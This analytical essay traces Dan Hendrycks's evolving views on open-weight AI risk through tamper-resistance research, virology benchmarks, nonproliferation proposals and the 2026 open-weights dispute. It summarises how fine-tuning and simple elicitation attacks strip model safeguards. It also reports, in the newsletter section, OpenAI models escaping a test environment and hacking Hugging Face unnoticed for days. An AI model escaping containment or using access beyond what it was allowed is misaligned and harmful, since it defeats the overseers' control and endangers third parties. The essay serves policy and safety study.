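| Model | General ability (MMLU, unrelated subjects) | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack, average |
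|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Full TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

All figures are percentages. The initial safeguard alone hides the knowledge well, but most of the knowledge returns after an attack. Full TAR keeps the average after an attack fairly close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. This was a real advance on earlier methods, most of which failed under most of the attacks.

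The safeguard also lowered the model's general ability by more than 12 points in the biosecurity experiment, compared with two points for RMU on Yi-34B. The average loss across the three subjects was 10.6 percent in the revised paper. A company competing to publish the best open-weight model would be reluctant to accept that loss, and users could pick a rival model without the safeguard.

Averaging results over many attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. In the first version, two attacks that used a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power defeated TAR. The researchers expected that later work could easily fix this, because they had already patched another weakness by adding a similar attack to the training. After that change, accuracy under the attack that exploited that weakness fell from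 58.7 to 29.7 percent. But this also means that the defence depended on the developer anticipating the right attack before releasing the model.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. In the first version of the paper, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 percent of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary Llama model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

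Models protected with TAR can still be fine-tuned for some harmless purposes. Training them on economics raised their scores in that subject, by about five points for the biosecurity version, without restoring much hazardous knowledge. But a user whose data happened to include some of the restricted material could end up with a model that performed badly at everything.

### The corrections

The paper's August 2024 abstract said that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The revised abstract changed "thousands" to "hundreds". It also no longer calls tamper resistance "a tractable problem", concluding only that progress on it is possible.

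Tamirisa and colleagues explain in an appendix that, after releasing the paper, they found that the data they had used to preserve ordinary abilities contained a significant amount of the material the model was supposed to forget. They had in effect been teaching the model some of the knowledge they were trying to remove. This left a weakness that people could exploit through prompts, without changing the weights. They cleaned the data and trained new models with the same method, and the weakness no longer appeared.

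Qi and colleagues re-evaluated the method and found that its durability at 1,000 steps depended on how the attacker's training data was shuffled. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a fault in a standard software tool, which had used default settings instead of theirs. As a result, their tests used only shuffling orders that had already appeared in the model's training. With the fault corrected, resistance held consistently for about 500 steps and then became unpredictable.

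The researchers deserve credit for publishing the corrections, and 500 steps is still far more than the 64 they trained against. But the change matters for policy because an attacker who finds 500 steps insufficient can run more, and the extra computing costs little for a model of this size. The original threat model was an attacker willing to fine-tune for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, and the corrected results no longer show reliable protection against that attacker.

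When the work came out, Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, wrote that the group had worked on the problem for months and "made substantial progress on it". He linked to a *Wired* article, *A New Trick Could Block the Misuse of Open Source AI* (Knight, 2024). The paper he co-wrote was more guarded. Its limitations section says that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and that the technique should supplement wider efforts to favour defenders over attackers.

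### Leaving the knowledge out in the first place

Both RMU and TAR start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, thinks that material should be kept out of the training data instead. If a model is never trained on a subject, an attacker has nothing to recover and must teach it from scratch.

A year after TAR, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), including Biderman, tested the idea by training models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Hendrycks was not an author. The filtering used less than one percent of the total training computation, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text. The researchers report that filtering beat existing methods applied after training by more than a factor of ten, with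 no loss of unrelated abilities.

One of the filters, a simple list of blocked terms, removed about 10 percent of the training data. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports that the team was surprised by how little this affected most benchmarks, and came to think that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. On this evidence, Biderman's objection was largely right, at least for biology. Filtering gave longer protection than TAR and reduced the model's ability much less.

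Developers have to filter data before training, so filtering can't fix a finished model. It also works better for subjects that form a fairly separate body of text than for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. Li and colleagues had found the same difficulty with unlearning.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool, much as a reader who has never studied virology can still follow a virology paper. More capable models will do this better. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one layer of defence among several. O'Brien, the lead author, is blunter in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, where he writes that filtering alone is "insufficient for open-weight safety" and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models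 improve.

### Later tests

Most of this research had assumed that an attacker would fine-tune the model to teach it something harmful. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked whether this is necessary, since ordinary pretrained models already contain a lot of harmful knowledge and an attacker may only need to elicit it. They tried simple, well-known attacks of this kind on safeguarded open-weight models, and the success rate rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent, depending on the test.

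Those tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests in general, not whether it can supply expert knowledge about weapons. They are therefore stronger evidence against safeguards that protect refusals than against those that remove knowledge. They still expose a gap in the earlier evaluations, because a safeguard that resists one kind of tampering very well can fail against an easier kind.

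When each team chooses its own attacks, results from different papers are hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built a common framework for testing how well models withstand fine-tuning and other tampering, and applied it to 21 models. Shared tests make it harder for a defence to look strong only because its inventors overlooked an attack, but the tests can still include only known attacks.

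Hendrycks later co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), a survey of 16 unsolved problems in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and the monitoring of models after release. Its more than a dozen authors include Steven Basart of CAIS and several researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They acknowledge that open weights allow more open research and testing, and they find still little research on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models. They want developers to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights.

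The survey has so many authors that it is weak evidence of Hendrycks's personal views on any one point. But co-authoring it fits with his work on TAR, since both treat the safety of open-weight models as a problem that researchers should try to solve. With the safeguards available in 2026, a developer publishing a model with dangerous biological knowledge could make that knowledge slower and more expensive to extract, but could not credibly promise that no one would extract it.

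## Positions of 2025 and 2026: nonproliferation and the dispute over open weights

By early 2025, SB 1047 had failed, and no known safeguard could reliably withstand an attacker who had a model's weights. Hendrycks then took his case to national governments. In March 2025, he, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which set out how states should handle AI as a matter of national security. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which Hendrycks advised.

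The strategy combines deterrence between rival powers, economic and military competitiveness, and nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, as governments already try to do with nuclear and biological weapons. It covers AI chips, model weights, and the safeguards on models in use.

### A red line for governments

The proposal on released weights is narrow. Its red line is publishing the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

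The 2025 red line depends on what a model can do. The 2023 paper had referred vaguely to "the most powerful systems", and SB 1047 had used computing and cost thresholds. Under the red line, a small model trained for biology would have to stay closed, while a far larger one without that skill could be released. This avoids Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 would miss small, specialized models. Developers can also comply by releasing only models that never learned virology.

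Under SB 1047, a company could have defended itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. A red line is a commitment between states that each government would have to enforce on the developers in its own territory. A company could not publish a model with the forbidden capability, even if it had taken reasonable care. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also discuss testing and liability, which apply directly to developers, but American courts have little power over a laboratory in Beijing.

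An agreement between states could therefore restrain the least cautious developer, who otherwise decides for everybody, but it would have to include every country with a capable laboratory. Breaches would be easy to spot because publishing weights is a public act, but by then the weights would be out. Governments would need to test models before release and agree on what "expert" means.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also takes a firmer view of computer attacks than Hendrycks did in 2023, when he and his co-authors called the balance between attackers and defenders "unclear". The 2025 paper argues that attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure, where operators are often slow to install fixes. This argument is reasonable for power grids and water systems but weaker for software that updates itself overnight.

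### The Virology Capabilities Test

A month later, researchers mostly from SecureBio and CAIS published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures this skill with 322 questions about problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. Many of the questions include images. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 expert virologists helped write the test, often drawing on difficulties in their own experiments. They aimed for questions that a web search would not answer. WMDP, the group's earlier benchmark, had mostly tested theory.

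To get a human baseline, the researchers gave virologists questions from their own specialities, excluding any they had written or reviewed. The experts averaged 22.1 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* reported that OpenAI's o3, the best model, scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and beat 94 percent of the virologists on the questions chosen for them. Among older models, GPT-4o beat 53 percent of the experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat about 75 percent. Hendrycks said in TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that models had theoretical knowledge before but were now gaining "a concerning amount of practical knowledge".

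The VCT is much better evidence on uplift than the 2023 study with Llama 2, which had no human baseline and tested what people could look up, but it is still a written exam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later model, describes the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Nobody in the VCT had to grow a virus with a model's help, so the results can't show how many more people would succeed with that help.

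Hendrycks drew a stronger conclusion in the AI Frontiers article, which he wrote with Laura Hiscott for CAIS's commentary site. They write of large language models (LLMs), "We have now demonstrated that LLMs amplify biorisk." They reason, as in the 2023 argument, that the risk grows with the number of capable people, and they compare a few hundred virologists from top programmes with hundreds of millions of people who can use a chatbot. Taken literally, this comparison would mean about a million times as many capable people. Hendrycks and Hiscott claim only that the risk rises by "orders of magnitude", but even that assumes that everyone with access could follow the advice. They concede that no freely available model could make and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise.

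They mainly propose obstacles that would slow an attacker down. They say AI companies should block detailed help with dangerous pathogens by default and lift the block for researchers who show that their work is legitimate. Laboratories that run experiments for remote customers should screen for hazardous genetic sequences. Developers should not make AI agents with expert virology skills easily available to people they have not vetted, because an agent could carry out steps that a chatbot only describes.

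The article does not mention open weights, but vetting works only while a company controls access. Once the weights are released, the only remaining obstacles are outside the model, such as genetic sequence screening. If Hendrycks is right that access to the skill is the main thing to control, a model with that skill has to stay closed, which is the red line he proposed in March.

CAIS reported that xAI, which Hendrycks was advising at the time, added safeguards because of the VCT results. This is one of the few visible signs that his warnings changed what a company did.

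### How much danger, and how soon

SecureBio later gave a less alarming assessment than the article. It reviewed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, would substantially enable catastrophes. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, SecureBio judged the risk "very low but not negligible" for known chemical and biological weapons, and found "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new ones.

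The organisation that helped show models beating virologists on an exam did not conclude that a strong model made catastrophe likely. The two findings are compatible, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment, time and the intent to kill. But the review is a reason not to treat a VCT score as a measure of danger. It also offers little reassurance about open weights, since an open-weight model with equal knowledge would lack Anthropic's controls and could be riskier.

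Much therefore depends on how long closed models keep their lead. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (reported in Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). The institute warned that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best cyber capabilities may be available without the same safeguards. Jack Clark drew attention to that warning in *Import AI 465* (2026). He works at Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the estimate is the institute's.

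The estimate doesn't cover biology. If the lag there were similar, open-weight models would have matched o3's virology score by about the end of 2025. In that case, either the world has already crossed the red line in *Superintelligence Strategy*, or "expert-level" has to mean more than beating experts on the VCT. A government that wanted to enforce the line would first need to determine which is true, probably by testing what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help.

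### The letter, and the threat of a ban

The argument became a public dispute in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American ones. The Week's *AI* relayed reports that the White House might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025, officials had considered a milder order that would have let American firms host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

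On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories by 2 August, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signers argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, whereas many people can examine an open model and fix its weaknesses. They do not ask for every model to be open, and they accept closed models for the hardest problems.

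Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The company said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, a position close to the red line Hendrycks and his co-authors had drawn.

CAIS replied to the letter in *AISN #78*, repeating that malicious users can strip an open-weight model's safeguards. The signers had said that open models also help defenders. CAIS answered that "the offense-defense balance generally favors attackers", and gave the example of a deadly pathogen. It argued that AI might speed up the search for a vaccine, but many people would die before the vaccine was ready.

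That example supports CAIS's claim for biology, but it doesn't justify the word "generally" because it gives little support for the claim in computer security, where a defender can sometimes distribute a fix within hours. A guest on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* made this distinction in August 2026. He expected hacking to increase but the damage to be manageable, and thought defenders might come out ahead in the long run. He considered biology different because factories cannot make countermeasures as quickly as software can be updated.

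The same issue of the newsletter contains good evidence for the companies' side. According to its lead story, OpenAI's own models, with their guardrails removed for a test, escaped from a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. OpenAI took several days to notice. Keeping the weights private did not keep those models under control. But OpenAI could still shut them down, whereas nobody could have shut down thousands of private copies of an open model.

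CAIS did not call for a ban in its reply, and a ban on Chinese models would do little to prevent malicious use. American companies would obey it, but a terrorist could download the weights from a server abroad. Axios noted in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) that American regulators cannot directly control what a Chinese laboratory releases. A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies told the administration that restrictions would weaken American startups without stopping the models from spreading. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) preferred mandatory safety tests for all models, foreign or American. Tests would at least show which models were dangerous, but like a ban, they would not stop a terrorist from downloading weights published abroad.

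A red line agreed between states would target the release itself, so China would have to accept it. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argued that China has not decided how to balance openness against security and control. Webster noted that Xi Jinping stressed security and control in the same July speech in which he called for the world to "encourage open source and openness". China would have to concede much less in a narrow agreement about biological weapons than in one that ended open releases.

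### The case for waiting

Scott Alexander, who had supported SB 1047, argued in August that people worried about AI should not campaign against open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he predicts that open-weight AI probably won't last, but he would wait for events to show this. He would put political effort into prevention only when waiting for a first small disaster would be too late.

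He thinks hacking does not meet that condition because criminals would first do billions of dollars of damage, prompting governments to act long before the internet collapsed. He thinks bioterrorism is scarier but also likely to give a warning. Most bioterrorists have been very bad at it, and the median attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. At that point, anthrax letters that would have killed one person will kill two, and governments will panic and ban everything.

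The best objection to this, which he also raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI makes weapons slightly better and the time it makes them vastly better. A simple model can illustrate how the chance of a warning depends on the attack rate and the length of that interval, though the rates used here are invented and nobody knows the real ones. If detectable AI-assisted attacks occur at random at a rate of r per year, and the interval lasts T years, the chance of getting no warning is e^(−rT). With one attack every two years and a two-year interval, that chance is about 37 percent. It falls to 5 percent if AI also triples the number of attempts, as Alexander's reply to the objection would suggest. But if the interval lasts only six months, the chance is 47 percent even with three times as many attempts.

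The poor record of past bioterrorists is evidence against Hendrycks's assumption that newcomers would be as dangerous as experts. But a median is the wrong measure of a risk that comes almost entirely from rare worst cases. The VCT also tests the practical troubleshooting skills that amateurs probably lack, so past attempts may be a poor guide to what attackers with a good model could do. Unlike anthrax, a contagious pathogen spreads from person to person, so the death toll could jump from zero to millions.

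The larger problem is that a ban after the first disaster could stop the next release but could not recall weights that people have already downloaded. Waiting is safe if the model behind the small disaster is too weak to help with a large one. That may well be true for hacking, because defenders can keep repairing their systems. In biology, the same model may cause a catastrophe if someone more capable uses it.

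Alexander's political argument is stronger. The companies behind the letter are powerful, SB 1047 had already failed, and a campaign against all open-weight models would probably lose. But Hendrycks proposes a much narrower red line. It would withhold one skill that very few people need and preserve nearly everything Alexander values about open models, including owning an AI that no company can restrict.

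### What changed, and when

Hendrycks's reasons for caution have changed little since 2023. He still worries most about biological weapons and about releases that nobody can undo. Neither the 2023 paper nor the 2025 strategy proposes banning all open-weight models. His favourable verdict on Llama 2 in November 2023 did not commit him to the same view of much stronger models.

The remedy Hendrycks favored changed. In 2023 he wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe enough to release, and in 2024 he backed a bill that would have required them to take reasonable care. By March 2025 he was asking governments to forbid a particular kind of release. Over the same period he came to think that attackers had the advantage against critical infrastructure, a question he had left open in 2023.

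Hendrycks broke most sharply with his earlier position on 18 November 2026, at the *New York Times*'s DealBook Summit. According to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, he said that he used to favour narrow technical rules but that companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". He called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as the protein model AlphaFold. Under his proposal, laboratories could keep selling access to their existing models. His position had changed by his own account, but the change concerns the training of models, open or closed, more than who may hold the weights.

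The panel's moderator said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. The same day, CAIS announced that it had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI behind a reputation for safety. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face also signed the statement, which takes no position on open weights.

Hendrycks's view of the 2026 dispute is harder to establish. The July reply to the companies' letter came from CAIS. He is a named author of some issues of its newsletter, such as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, but that doesn't mean every statement in the reply is his. He does not appear to have said publicly whether the United States should ban Chinese models. It is also unclear what he thought of DeepSeek's releases, OpenAI's gpt-oss, or the Grok weights that xAI published while he was its adviser.
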